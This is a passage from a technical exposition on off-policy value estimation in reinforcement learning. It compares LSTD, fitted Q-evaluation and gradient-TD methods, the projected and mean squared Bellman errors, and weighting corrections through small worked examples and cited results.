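and the last matrix stays the same size however long the log is. Multiplying it by θ on both sides gives γ² times the average variance of f(s',π), which is the part of the noise term that biases the empirical MSBE when rewards do not depend on the next state. The regression view and the bias–variance view thus describe one fault. In *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010), the same reasoning leads to LSTD for systems whose state is hidden. In an energy-storage application, *Least Squares Policy Iteration with Instrumental Variables vs. Direct Policy Search* (2014) likewise rejects the plain least-squares estimator as typically inconsistent.

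The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, a quantity correlated with the true inputs but not with the noise. Bradtke and Barto proved that φ qualifies. The pair (s,a) determines φ before the environment draws the next state, so φ carries no information about ζ. Multiplying the equation r = ψᵀθ* + noise by φ and averaging removes the noise and gives b = Aθ*.

The ten-episode log from the previous section, with six visits to B, illustrates the effect of the instrument. For B's value, the least-squares fit requires the TD errors, weighted by ψ, to sum to zero. This weight is +1 on steps that leave B and −1 on steps that enter it, so TD errors at A affect B's value, and the fit is (0.6, 0.8, 0.3). LSTD instead weights the errors by the instrument, which is 1 on steps that leave B and 0 on all other steps. All the steps that leave B end with reward 1, so LSTD gives B a value of exactly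 1, and its full solution is (0.6, 1, 0). Only A's value still has sampling error, which comes from the six-to-four split.

*Properties of the Least Squares Temporal Difference learning algorithm* (Ciosek, 2013) interprets the same estimator as two-stage least squares, a standard method in econometrics. The first stage regresses ψ on φ, which filters out the part of ψ that the features cannot predict. The second stage regresses the reward on the fitted values.

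Randomness in the transitions still slows LSTD down. Bradtke and Barto tested this on randomly generated processes with five and fifty states, comparing a recursive version of LSTD with a normalised form of TD learning. They scaled the rewards so that the variance of the TD error at the true values ranged from 0.1 to 1,000, and averaged 100 runs at each setting. The time recursive LSTD took to bring every weight within 0.01 of its true value grew in proportion to this variance. In the five-state process, recursive LSTD was at least twice as fast as the TD method at every variance level. In the fifty-state process, the TD method never reached that accuracy at any setting they tried. This variance is the noise term of the empirical MSBE, evaluated at the true function. It changes the solution found by least squares on ψ, but only increases the number of transitions LSTD needs.

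### What LSTD converges to

The instrumental-variable argument assumed that Q^π is in F. Without that assumption, no θ* satisfies E[r|s,a] = ψ̄ᵀθ*. Ciosek handles this case by adding a misspecification error to the equation, equal to the Bellman error at the solution. By the definition of the solution, this error is orthogonal to the features, so it also vanishes in expectation after multiplication by φ. *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) similarly notes that, for Q-functions, the instrumental-variable interpretation requires the structural equation to hold, but LSTD's convergence does not.

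When A is invertible, LSTD converges to the projected fixed point as the log grows. This fixed point is Q^π only if Q^π is in F. If it is, the Bellman error of Q^π is zero at every pair, so its weights θ* satisfy Aθ* = b, and they are the only solution because A is invertible. Bradtke and Barto stated their convergence theorems for feature sets that can represent any value function, but the features only need to represent Q^π.

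This result does not require Bellman completeness. For example, the class (10θ, 9θ) contains Q^π but is not complete, and LSTD still returns the correct θ = 1 on the coin-toss log, because A = ½·10·(10 − 9) + ½·9·(9 − 9) = 5 and b = ½·10·1 = 5.

Realizability and coverage together do not guarantee that A is invertible. In an example that Scherrer analyses, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and a single feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. If the log visits both states equally, A = 5/2 − 3γ, which is zero at γ = 5/6. With zero rewards, the true value function is zero and belongs to F, yet every θ satisfies f = ΠTf, so the equation cannot identify the right θ even with an infinite log. If the rewards make b nonzero, no θ satisfies the equation. When A is close to singular, a solution exists, but small sampling errors in A and b can cause large errors in θ. Independent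 features are enough to make A invertible if the weighting is the target policy's own stationary distribution, as Ciosek shows, but not always if the log comes from another policy.

### FQE repeats the projection

FQE reaches the projected fixed point by a different route. With unlimited data, each round of regression gives exactly

f_{k+1} = ΠTf_k.

If an FQE step leaves f unchanged, then f = ΠTf, so if FQE converges, its limit is a projected fixed point. In the class that fixes the value of right at 0, FQE starting from θ = 0 gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, converging to 10.

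For linear features, the FQE update is θ_{k+1} = θ_k + C⁻¹(b − Aθ_k), so the weights stop changing exactly when Aθ = b. On a finite log, the same holds with sample averages in place of C, A and b. FQE and LSTD therefore return identical weights from the same log, provided that FQE converges and the sample matrices are invertible. Buşoniu and colleagues call the iterative linear version least-squares policy evaluation. It solves a linear system many times, whereas LSTD solves one only once, but it can use a good initial guess.

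Each round of FQE multiplies the difference between the current parameters and the fixed point by the matrix I − C⁻¹A. FQE therefore converges from every starting point only if repeated multiplication by this matrix shrinks every difference to zero. Suppose F contains the functions (2θ, θ) in the one-state process with the coin-toss log. Then C = 2.5, A = −0.2 and b = 1. LSTD returns θ = −5, a negative value in a process with no negative rewards, while FQE moves 8% further from −5 in each round and diverges. Mismatch between the log and the target policy makes this possible. In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) say FQE can diverge because the Bellman operator shrinks the largest gap between two functions, whereas regression controls the average gap under the log's distribution. If F is Bellman complete, the projection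 has no effect on Tf, so FQE just applies T repeatedly.

Ordinary TD learning has the same fixed point as FQE and LSTD. With linear features, its average update is proportional to b − Aθ, so it can converge only where Aθ = b.

### Minimising the PBE by gradient descent

In 2009, Sutton and colleagues proposed gradient-TD methods, which minimise the PBE itself one transition at a time and so remain stable on off-policy data with linear features. Half the gradient of the PBE is

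E[(φ − γφ')φᵀ] · C⁻¹ · E[φδ_f].

Two of these averages involve the next state, as in the gradient of the MSBE. Here, however, they run over the whole log, so the algorithm can learn part of the product from earlier transitions. It keeps a second weight vector h, which estimates C⁻¹E[φδ_f], the coefficients from regressing the TD error on the features. One version, GTD2, makes two updates for each transition:

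h ← h + β(δ_f − φᵀh)φ

θ ← θ − α(φ − γφ')(φᵀh),

where α and β are step sizes. The first update is ordinary regression, and the second uses the regression's prediction φᵀh in place of a second sample of the next state.

Another version, TDC (TD with gradient corrections), changes the second update to θ ← θ − α(δ_f φ − γφ'(φᵀh)), the usual TD update plus a correction. According to Patterson and colleagues, the main complaints about these methods are the extra set of weights and, for state values, the variance from importance ratios. They also report that practitioners tend to prefer TD learning with heuristics. For a fixed log and a modest number of features, LSTD solves the problem directly. Gradient-TD methods are more useful when there are too many features to store a d×d matrix.

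### Nonlinear function classes

The formula for the PBE, the Pythagorean identity and LSTD all rely on F being a linear space. The functions a neural network can express usually form a curved set. Finding the member closest to Tf is then a training problem that may have several local minima, and the closest member may not be unique. For example, if Tf lies halfway between two isolated members of F, both can be closest. The difference between two members of F may also lie outside F, so the proof of the Pythagorean identity fails.

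Maei and colleagues worked around this in 2009 by treating the network as linear near its current parameters, with the gradient ∇f(s,a) as the feature vector. These features change with θ, so the gradient of the objective involves second derivatives of the network. Patterson and colleagues say this algorithm has not been widely adopted. They instead separate the two roles of F by projecting the Bellman error onto an auxiliary class G, which may be larger than F. As G grows, the objective moves closer to the MSBE.

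They require the class used for projection to be convex, that is, to contain every weighted average of its members. They argue that this is a mild restriction because theorists have expressed many kinds of neural network as convex classes. van der Laan and Kallus are more cautious, since standard networks of finite width are not convex and fall outside their guarantees. FQE needs only a regression method, not a formula for the projection, so an analyst can run it with any network. The network and the logged data determine whether that regression finds the closest function and whether repeating it converges.

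## Why the two objectives choose different value functions

The MSBE and the PBE can disagree even when the process has two states and the value function has one weight. If the dynamics and rewards are deterministic and the logged data is unlimited, the empirical MSBE is unbiased, so any disagreement comes from the projection. In the deterministic examples below, each state has one action, so a candidate value function f(s) depends only on the state. The true value is v(s).

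### Two states and one weight

The process is the one from the previous section, where its matrix A was singular at γ = 5/6. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and F contains the functions (w, 2w). The log again visits both states equally often, but the rewards are now r₁ and r₂. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis published this process with zero rewards in 1996, and Scherrer added rewards to compare the two objectives.

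The Bellman errors of (w, 2w) are

(1 − 2γ)w − r₁ in state 1 and (2 − 2γ)w − r₂ in state 2.

The PBE is zero when these errors, multiplied by the features 1 and 2, add up to zero. Solving for w gives the projected fixed point,

w_TD = (r₁ + 2r₂)/(5 − 6γ).

The MSBE is the average of the two squared errors. Setting its derivative to zero gives

w_BR = ((1 − 2γ)r₁ + (2 − 2γ)r₂)/((1 − 2γ)² + (2 − 2γ)²).

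With γ = 0.9, r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, the true values are 9 and 10. This is the one-state process again, with "right" corresponding to state 1 and "left" to state 2, so LSTD again returns −5.

| Function | w | PBE | MSBE | Mean squared value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to v | 5.8 | 1.87 | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Projected fixed point (LSTD) | −5 | 0 | 10 | 298 |
| MSBE minimiser | 0.294 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 82 |
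| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 90.5 |

Both objectives rank the most accurate of these four functions last. The true values are nearly equal, but every function in F makes the value of state 2 twice that of state 1. If w is large enough to be about right, state 1 has a value of w but a target of 1.8w, so its Bellman error is large. The MSBE minimiser has w near zero, which keeps that error small but makes it barely more accurate than predicting zero everywhere. At LSTD's solution, w = −5, the Bellman errors are 4 and −2, which cancel in the PBE because 1·4 + 2·(−2) = 0.

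Scherrer found that in this process the MSBE minimiser is more accurate than LSTD for every choice of rewards and discount factor. The difference is greatest near γ = 5/6, where the denominator 5 − 6γ is zero. As γ approaches that value from either side, LSTD's error grows without limit, while the MSBE minimiser's error stays bounded.

### Divergence with the truth in the class

With zero rewards, the true value function is zero, which is in F at w = 0. Both formulas return w = 0, except that w_TD is undefined at γ = 5/6. The two objectives differ in how strongly they penalise nonzero w. At γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the PBE is 0.016, the MSBE is 0.34, and the mean squared value error is 2.5. At γ = 5/6, the PBE is zero for every w, while the MSBE at w = 1 is about 0.28.

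FQE does worse than either formula. Its targets are 2γw in both states, and regressing them onto (w', 2w') gives w' = (1·2γw + 2·2γw)/5, so each round applies

w ← (6γ/5)w.

The multiplier exceeds 1 when γ > 5/6. At γ = 0.9, 100 rounds of FQE increase w from 1 to about 2,200, even with unlimited, noise-free data covering both states.

The regression step in FQE makes w grow, not the Bellman operator. The operator maps (w, 2w) to (1.8w, 1.8w), which reduces the largest entry from 2w to 1.8w. The regression then fits these two equal targets with a function whose second entry is twice its first. The best fit is (1.08w, 2.16w), whose largest entry is larger than the original 2w. F is realizable but not Bellman complete, since (1.8w, 1.8w) lies outside it unless w = 0.

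### Two start states that share a value

In 2009, Sutton and colleagues described a process for which the PBE is the better objective instead. Episodes start in A₁ or A₂ with equal probability. A₁ leads to B, which ends the episode with reward 1, and A₂ leads to C, which ends it with reward 0. The steps out of A₁ and A₂ have reward 0, and γ = 1. The features do not distinguish A₁ from A₂, so F must give both the same value a, but it can give B and C any values b and c. The true values are 1 for A₁ and B, and 0 for A₂ and C.

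Each of the four states accounts for a quarter of the log, so the MSBE is

¼[(a − b)² + (a − c)² + (b − 1)² + c²].

This is the same expression as the expected squared TD error in the two-branch example, and it has the same minimiser, (a, b, c) = (½, ¾, ¼). In that example, the wrong answer came from estimating the MSBE with a single next state. Here the expression is the exact MSBE because every transition is deterministic, so a second sample of the next state would change nothing.

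The projected fixed point is (½, 1, 0). B and C each have their own feature, so their Bellman errors must be zero, which gives b = 1 and c = 0. A₁ and A₂ share a feature, so their errors only need to add up to zero, and a = ½ achieves this with errors of −½ and +½. No function in F is closer to the true values.

Patterson and colleagues call the cause "backwards bootstrapping". Minimising a squared Bellman error moves a state's value toward its successor's value, and also moves the successor's value back toward the state's. The Bellman errors at A₁ and A₂ can't both be zero unless b = c, so the MSBE falls if b and c move closer together. At its minimum, all four states have Bellman errors of the same size, ¼.

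How far b and c move depends on how often each state appears in the log. Suppose the log contains nine visits to each start state for every visit to B or C, perhaps because many records stop after one step. The MSBE minimiser then has b = 0.55 and c = 0.45. The estimate for B is close to ½ even though the log is unlimited and every visit to B has a reward of exactly 1. The projected fixed point is still (½, 1, 0).

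An auxiliary class G larger than F can bring the problem back, because if G can give A₁ and A₂ different values, their errors no longer cancel when projected onto G. Patterson and colleagues conclude that any projection class other than F has the same problem here unless it maps the errors at the two start states to zero.

### Why earlier states distort later ones

Scherrer generalises this example by dividing the states into two groups. The process can move from the earlier states to the later ones but never back. Writing x for the values of the later states and y for those of the earlier ones, the Bellman equation splits into

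x = r_x + γP_xx x

y = r_y + γP_yx x + γP_yy y,

where each P holds the transition probabilities from one group to another. The equation for x does not involve y, so it can be solved separately. This structure is called block-triangular. Suppose F can represent any values at the later states but only some at the earlier ones.

LSTD then gets every later value exactly right, because with a free parameter for each later state, Aθ = b forces the Bellman error there to be zero, and the first equation has only one solution. The MSBE minimiser generally does not, because x also appears in the second equation. If F cannot satisfy that equation, a small change in x can reduce the errors at the earlier states, while the squared Bellman error at the later states grows only quadratically with the size of the change.

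Scherrer points out that this could matter a great deal for control, since decisions in earlier states depend on the values of later ones. In the shared-state example, the values of B and C should differ by 1, but under the MSBE minimiser they differ by only ½. The minimiser still ranks B above C, but if going to B carried a penalty of 0.6, its values would favour C even though B would still be the better choice.

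The two-state process has the same triangular structure, since state 1 leads to state 2 and never the reverse. But a single weight sets both values in F, so LSTD cannot set the value of state 2 separately. LSTD's advantage therefore depends on F being flexible in later states.

### Two projections of the true value function

Scherrer's main result describes both solutions geometrically. Write P for the matrix of transition probabilities under the target policy and L for I − γP. Since v = r + γPv, the Bellman error of any f is

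f − Tf = L(f − v).

Both solutions make the Bellman error average to zero when multiplied by each test function, with one test function per feature. The test functions are the features themselves for LSTD, and Lφ, the features minus their discounted values at the next state, for the MSBE. The Bellman error equals L(f − v), so each condition also constrains the value error f − v.

In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, the conditions are

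- for LSTD, f(1) − v(1) = 0.7·(f(2) − v(2)), and
- for the MSBE minimiser, f(1) − v(1) = 0.925·(f(2) − v(2)).

The two values of a value function can be drawn as a point in the plane. The true value function v is the point (9, 10), and F is the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). Each method moves v along a fixed direction until it meets the line. The direction is (0.7, 1) for LSTD and (0.925, 1) for the MSBE minimiser. Moving at a right angle to the line, as in an ordinary projection, gives the function in F closest to v. A projection along any other direction is called oblique.

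LSTD is singular at γ = 5/6 because its path is then parallel to F and never meets it. The path's direction is (3γ − 2, 1), which is (0.5, 1) at γ = 5/6. At γ = 0.9 the path is still nearly parallel to F, and starting from (9, 10) it doesn't meet F until (−5, −10). The MSBE minimiser's path would be parallel to F only if Lφ were zero in every state the log covers. With full coverage and γ < 1 this is impossible because L is invertible.

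If v is in F, projecting it onto F leaves it unchanged, so both methods return v whenever their solutions exist. Scherrer states this as a corollary for every oblique projection of this kind. Even when v is in F, the algorithm used to find the solution can diverge, as FQE does in the two-state process.

If v is not in F, the angle between the path and F determines how much the method magnifies the smallest possible error. The angle does not depend on the rewards. Whatever the rewards, in the two-state process at γ = 0.9, LSTD's mean squared value error is about 47 times the minimum, and the MSBE minimiser's is about 13 times the minimum. In larger problems the ratio varies with the rewards, but Scherrer gives an upper limit computed from matrices whose dimensions do not exceed the number of features. Some choice of rewards reaches this limit.

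Neither method uses the direction that gives the best approximation. Finding that direction requires the inverse of L, which sums over all future steps. TD(λ) methods, which mix one-step targets with longer returns, move toward this direction as λ approaches 1 and reach it at λ = 1. Offline, longer returns reintroduce the products of importance ratios.

More recently, Patterson and colleagues showed that the minimiser of the generalised PBE is also an oblique projection of the true value function when the auxiliary class G contains F. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) extends this idea to finding an optimal policy. The operator then takes a maximum over actions, so the objective is no longer a single quadratic, but its stationary points still satisfy an obliquely projected equation under a condition that excludes parallel directions.

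### Scherrer's simulation

Small examples can favour either method, so in 2010 Scherrer compared them on random problems. The state spaces had between 2 and 30 states, with every possible number of features up to the number of states. For each combination he drew 20 random sets of features and state weights, and 20 random chains with random rewards. At each step, a chain either moved to the next state or stayed where it was, with a random probability, and it never left the last state. He did this for discount factors of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, giving about 186,000 problems per discount factor.

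Scherrer computed both solutions exactly from the known transition probabilities, so the comparison had no sampling noise. The projected fixed point was closer to the true values in more than half of the problems at every size. The MSBE minimiser had the smaller average error, however. The gap between the two was much larger on problems where the fixed point was worse, and the fixed point's average error had large spikes where the projected equation was nearly singular. Scherrer concluded that TD is riskier. His error bounds rarely predicted which method would be more accurate on a given problem, unless the number of features was close to the number of states.

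The simulation is now mostly of historical interest, and its design limits what we can conclude from it about practice. The chains drift toward their last state and stay there, so the target policy's long-run distribution puts all its weight on that state. Random weights therefore never match that distribution, and under such a mismatch the projected equation can become singular. The simulation also avoided the MSBE's double-sampling problem by using exact calculation. Scherrer expected that, with a fixed number of samples, noise would affect the MSBE minimiser more.

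### Why the weighting matters

The projection depends on μ, and so does LSTD's accuracy. The classical guarantee, which Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997, covers the case where μ is the stationary distribution of the target policy, meaning the long-run frequency with which that policy visits each state. The projected fixed point f then satisfies

‖f − v‖_μ ≤ ‖Πv − v‖_μ / √(1 − γ²).

The right side is the smallest error possible in F, multiplied by about 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99.

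The proof is short. If a state is drawn from the stationary distribution, the next state has the same distribution. Averaging a function over next states can only reduce its mean square, so T brings any two functions closer together by a factor of γ or better. Projection never moves functions apart. Since f = ΠTf and v = Tv, it follows that ‖f − Πv‖ ≤ γ‖f − v‖. The differences f − Πv and Πv − v are orthogonal, so

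‖f − v‖² = ‖f − Πv‖² + ‖Πv − v‖² ≤ γ²‖f − v‖² + ‖Πv − v‖²,

and rearranging gives the bound. The same argument shows that FQE converges, because each round shrinks the distance between any two candidates by at least a factor of γ.

With other weights, averaging over next states can increase a function's mean square. In the two-state process with equal weights, the function (0, 1) has a mean square of ½. Both states lead to state 2, so averaging over next states gives (1, 1), with a mean square of 1. State 1 makes up half of the logged data, but the target policy leaves it after one step and never returns. If a fraction q of the log comes from state 2, FQE multiplies w by 2γ(1 + q)/(1 + 3q) in each round. At γ = 0.9, this factor is less than 1 only when q is above two-thirds.

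### Kolter's example

The mismatch can be small. Kolter's *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011) gives an example with two states, each of which leads to either state with probability ½. The randomness of these transitions does not affect the limit of LSTD. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so w = 1 gives the exact value in the first state and an error of only 0.001 in the second.

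The target policy visits both states equally often, and when the log does too, LSTD returns w ≈ 0.998. If 71% of the log comes from the first state, LSTD returns about 3.7, and at 71.2% it returns about −5.3. Between these two percentages, A passes through zero, and the error of the projected fixed point has no upper limit. This happens even though the function class is nearly perfect and the log is unlimited and covers the target policy well, with a density ratio below 2 in both states.

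Kolter concludes that convergence is not enough to recommend an off-policy algorithm. Gradient-TD methods are stable on such a log but converge to the same fixed point as LSTD. The exact MSBE minimiser does well here, with w ≈ 0.98 when 71% of the weight is on the first state. Patterson and colleagues redrew the example with this comparison and found that slightly enlarging the projection class G also removes the failure.

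Kolter's remedy was to reweight the logged transitions to the nearest distribution in a convex set he identified. For each distribution in that set, averaging over next states and then projecting does not increase the norm of any function in F, and he proved an error bound for the fixed point.

Another common response is regularisation, which adds a penalty η on the size of the weights so that LSTD solves (A + η)w = b. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, this gives w = 1/(η − 0.2). A penalty of 0.1 changes the answer from −5 to −10, and one of 0.2 makes the equation singular. A penalty of 0.372 gives the best weight, 5.8, but the analyst would need to know the true values to choose it. *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (Manek and Kolter, 2022) shows that some problems have no good penalty. In its three-state example, F nearly contains the true function, but for a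 certain log distribution no penalty makes the regularised solution more accurate than predicting zero everywhere.

### Emphatic weighting

*Emphatic* methods change the weights during learning. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) introduced them as an alternative to gradient-TD methods. The idea is to count each logged state as the start of an excursion under the target policy, and to give extra weight to the states that the excursion would visit next. For a log with state frequencies d_b, this gives the follow-on weighting

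d_b + γd_bP + γ²d_bP² + …,

where each multiplication by P moves the distribution one step forward under the target policy.

The algorithm does not need to know P. For each trajectory, it keeps a running number that starts at 1. At every step, it multiplies this number by γ and the last importance ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), adds 1, and then multiplies the ordinary TD update by the result. It learns only one set of weights, while gradient-TD methods need two. The running number can still vary a lot because it contains products of importance ratios, although discounting and the added 1 make it less extreme than a full-trajectory weight.

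In the two-state example, state 1 has a follow-on weight of 0.5 and state 2 has 9.5, or 5% and 95% of the total. With these weights, LSTD returns w = 5.59 instead of −5. Its mean squared value error, still measured with equal weights on both states, falls from 298 to 6.5, compared with a minimum of 6.4. On Kolter's chain, the same correction changes the state weights from 71:29 to roughly 50:50, and LSTD returns w ≈ 0.999. The MSBE minimiser's error in the two-state example also falls, from 82 to 30.

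The weighting that gives the best fit can therefore differ from the weighting used to judge it. Patterson and colleagues tested this on a random walk with 19 states, a reward of +1 at one end and −1 at the other, and γ = 0.99. They drew target and behaviour policies at random, and used four kinds of features that could not represent the true value function. They calculated the exact solution for both objectives under three weightings (the behaviour policy's, the target policy's and the emphatic one), averaging over a million random draws for each setting.

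The behaviour policy's weighting gave the least accurate solutions, even when the same weighting defined the error. The PBE with emphatic weights was the most accurate in nearly every comparison, though the target policy's own weights were slightly better when they also defined the error. The MSBE showed no advantage over the PBE. The problem is small and solved exactly, as in Scherrer's simulation, but the results suggest that the weights caused much of the PBE's poor average there.

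Learning the emphatic weights can cause its own problems. Manek and Kolter studied a method that fits a model of the weights by regularised TD learning alongside the value function. On their three-state example, the method finds the right answer without regularisation, but certain penalties on the weight model distort the weights enough to make the value error arbitrarily large.

### Occupancy-weighted FQE

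van der Laan and Kallus apply the same principle to FQE. They weight each logged transition in the regression by the ratio d_β/μ, where d_β is a discounted occupancy of the target policy,

d_β = (1 − β) Σ βᵗ ξPᵗ.

Here ξ is the distribution of state-action pairs with the state drawn from the log and the action from the target policy, P is the operator that moves one step forward under that policy, and β is a discount factor that may differ from γ. The targets do not change. When β = γ, the state frequencies under d_β are the follow-on weights rescaled to sum to 1.

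If β is greater than γ² and F is closed and convex, each round of this weighted FQE shrinks the distance between any two candidates by a factor of at least

γ/√β,

with distance measured under d_β. The reason is that d_β = (1 − β)ξ + βd_βP, so moving d_β one step forward can raise the frequency of any pair by a factor of at most 1/β. Averaging over next pairs therefore increases a function's mean square by at most 1/β, and its length by at most 1/√β. Multiplying by γ gives the contraction factor. Bellman completeness plays no role in this argument.

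With β = γ = 0.9, the factor is about 0.949. In the two-state example, the weights are 0.1 for transitions out of state 1 and 1.9 for those out of state 2. Each round of FQE then multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.912, so FQE converges to 5.59, whereas it diverges without the weights. A larger β brings the factor closer to γ, but it usually makes the weights more uneven, so the fit depends on fewer transitions.

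The fixed point is also at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times as far from the true value function as the closest function in F. This factor is about 19.5 for β = γ = 0.9. If F is linear, the orthogonality argument from the on-policy proof reduces the factor to 1/√(1 − γ²/β), or about 3.2 for the same β and γ.

In practice the analyst must estimate the ratio d_β/μ. van der Laan and Kallus show that errors in the ratio affect a regression only through the part of Tf that F cannot represent. If F is Bellman complete, that part is zero, and errors in the weights have no effect in the limit. If F contains Q^π but is not Bellman complete, the effect shrinks as the candidates approach Q^π. Ordinary FQE implicitly sets the ratio to 1 everywhere, so its error in the ratio does not shrink as the log grows.

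*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) provides the companion method used to estimate the ratio. The method starts with a ratio of 1 and refits it repeatedly. In each round, it fits a new ratio so that the reweighted log matches a mixture of fresh draws from ξ, with weight 1 − β, and the currently weighted log moved one step forward, with weight β. The fit uses no rewards. If the class chosen for the ratio contains the true ratio, F contains Q^π, and the log covers the target policy, the combined procedure recovers Q^π as the log grows. This is consistent with the finding that realizability and coverage alone are not enough, because the procedure also assumes that the ratio class contains the true ratio.

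Van der Laan and Kallus compared weighted and unweighted FQE on a random version of cart-pole, using 50 logs of 25,000 transitions each and β = γ = 0.98. Weighting reduced the average absolute error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15, and it helped on 44 of the 50 logs. With the estimated weights, a typical log gave about the same statistical precision as three-quarters as many unweighted transitions. For logs with more extreme weights, the paper suggests raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the regression more stable but means the weights no longer match the target policy's occupancy exactly.

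## When data cannot determine the Bellman error

The comparisons in the previous section used an MSBE computed from known transition probabilities. Whether the MSBE can be inferred from a log alone depends on how often states recur and how the log records them.

In a small tabular problem, repeated visits to a state-action pair (s,a) provide the second next state needed for an unbiased estimate of the MSBE. A log of 1,000 transitions drawn uniformly from the 22 state-action pairs of the forest problem contains about 22,700 sets of two visits to the same (s,a). The data then determine the MSBE, and the empirical version is biased only because it does not use the repeated visits.

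In a large or continuous space, almost every state-action pair in the log appears only once. If n transitions are drawn uniformly at random from N state-action pairs, the expected number of ways to choose two transitions that share a pair is n(n−1)/(2N). For a million transitions and a trillion pairs, that is about 0.5. Jiang and Xie point out that an infinite log can revisit every pair infinitely often only if the space is discrete, but that the distinction between discrete and continuous spaces is less clear when the log is finite.

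A learner that receives only features cannot distinguish states with the same features, so even an infinite log may not determine the MSBE.

### Two processes with the same log

Two processes from earlier sections show that data can fail to determine the Bellman error. In the two-branch process, episodes start in A and a coin toss sends them to B or C. In the shared-state process, the coin toss decides whether an episode starts in A₁ or A₂, and everything after that is fixed. An analyst who sees both start states as "A" gets the same logs from both processes. Half the episodes are A, reward 0, B, reward 1, and the other half are A, reward 0, C, reward 0. These are complete episodes, so recording whole trajectories doesn't distinguish the processes.

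For the two-branch process, the MSBE of a candidate (a, b, c) is

½(a − (b + c)/2)² + ¼(b − 1)² + ¼c².

The Bellman error of the shared-state process is the same expression plus (b − c)²/8, the noise term from the two-branch example. The extra term appears because the coin toss happens before A₁ or A₂, so their errors are squared separately, whereas in the two-branch process the toss happens after A and the Bellman error averages over it before squaring.

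| Objective | Two-branch, at (½, 1, 0) | Two-branch, at (½, ¾, ¼) | Shared-state, at (½, 1, 0) | Shared-state, at (½, ¾, ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSBE | 0 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Expected squared TD error | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| PBE | 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/32 |
| Mean squared value error | 0 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 5/32 |

The MSBE is smallest at (½, 1, 0) in one process and at (½, ¾, ¼) in the other. Both processes generate logs with the same distribution, so any fitting method's estimates also have the same distribution in both cases. A method that converges to the minimiser for one process as the log grows therefore cannot converge to the minimiser for the other.

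The value error also differs between the processes, but only by a constant. In the shared-state process, a single value a can't match true values of 1 and 0, which adds 1/8 to every candidate's score. The candidate with the lowest value error is therefore (½, 1, 0) in both processes. The projected fixed point is the same in both, since the PBE depends only on averages that the analyst can observe.

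### Sutton and Barto's example

Sutton and Barto call the MSBE "not learnable". In machine learning, this usually means that something can't be learned from a reasonable number of examples, but they mean that no amount of data can determine it. Their main example is a pair of processes that run forever.

In the simpler process, A leads to B with reward 0. From B, the process either stays in B with reward −1 or returns to A with reward 1, with equal probability. The other process has an extra state B′ that looks the same as B. A leads to B or B′ with equal probability and reward 0. B always returns to A with reward 1, while B′ gives reward −1 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability. In both processes the analyst sees a single A and then a run of Bs, each followed by −1 except the last, which is followed by 1. A run has length k with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

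Assigning zero to every state is exactly right in the simpler process, so its MSBE there is zero. In the process with B′, the three states each make up a third of the log, and the same function has Bellman errors of −1 at B and +1 at B′. Its MSBE is 2/3, and it is not the minimiser. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

a = −γ/(1 + γ + γ²) and b = −a/2,

or about (−0.33, 0.17) at γ = 0.9. (Sutton and Barto give the limit as γ approaches 1 as (−½, 0), whereas this formula gives (−⅓, ⅙). The MSBE is nearly flat between these points, and the argument only needs the minimiser to differ from zero.)

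A has its own weight and a true value of 0, but minimising the Bellman error makes its estimated value negative, because that estimate appears in the target for B, 1 + γa, and lowering it reduces the error at B. The true values of B and B′ are 1 and −1, so the shared value that minimises the value error is 0. The projected fixed point is also zero everywhere in both processes.

### The process for which the empirical MSBE is exact

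The empirical MSBE of f is exactly its true MSBE in a constructed process with hidden states. For each logged transition (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, s'ᵢ), this process has a separate copy of the pair (sᵢ, aᵢ) that always gives reward rᵢ and leads to s'ᵢ. When the target policy then picks an action in s'ᵢ, the process enters one of the copies of the resulting pair at random. If the log has no such pair, the process can continue in any way, because that pair has no weight in the MSBE. The learner cannot distinguish copies of the same pair, so f must give them all the same value.

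Each copy has only one possible next state, so the Bellman error at copy i is the TD error of transition i. Averaging the squared errors over all copies gives the empirical MSBE. Its minimiser is the exact MSBE minimiser for a process that could have produced the log. Splitting the two-branch process in this way gives the shared-state process, and splitting the other process in Sutton and Barto's pair gives the process with B′.

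The same reasoning limits what the true MSBE can be. Write x for what the analyst sees of a state-action pair and z for the full pair, including anything hidden. Conditioning on more information before squaring can't lower the average square, so

E[E[δ_f | x]²] ≤ E[E[δ_f | z]²] ≤ E[δ_f²].

The middle term is the MSBE. The outer terms depend only on observable quantities, so even with unlimited data the analyst can at best place the MSBE in the interval between them. At (½, 1, 0) this interval runs from 0 to 1/8, and its endpoints are the MSBEs of the two-branch and shared-state processes.

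### The identifiable Bellman error

Patterson and colleagues respond by changing the objective so that observable data determine it. Their starting point is that y² is the largest value of 2yh − h² over all numbers h, reached at h = y. Applying this at each state gives

MSBE(f) = max over h of E[2δ_f h(s) − h(s)²],

where h can be any function of the state. The best h is the Bellman error itself. The TD error is no longer squared, which also makes this form useful for minimax estimation.

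They then point out that in Sutton and Barto's example f depends only on the features, but h depends on the full state. If the learner can't observe the state, h should not depend on it either. Restricting h to functions of the features gives what they call the Identifiable BE. The best h is then the average TD error over all transitions with the same features, so the objective equals E[E[δ_f | x]²], the lower end of the interval above. In the shared-state process the objective is zero at (½, 1, 0), and in both of Sutton and Barto's processes it is zero for the zero function.

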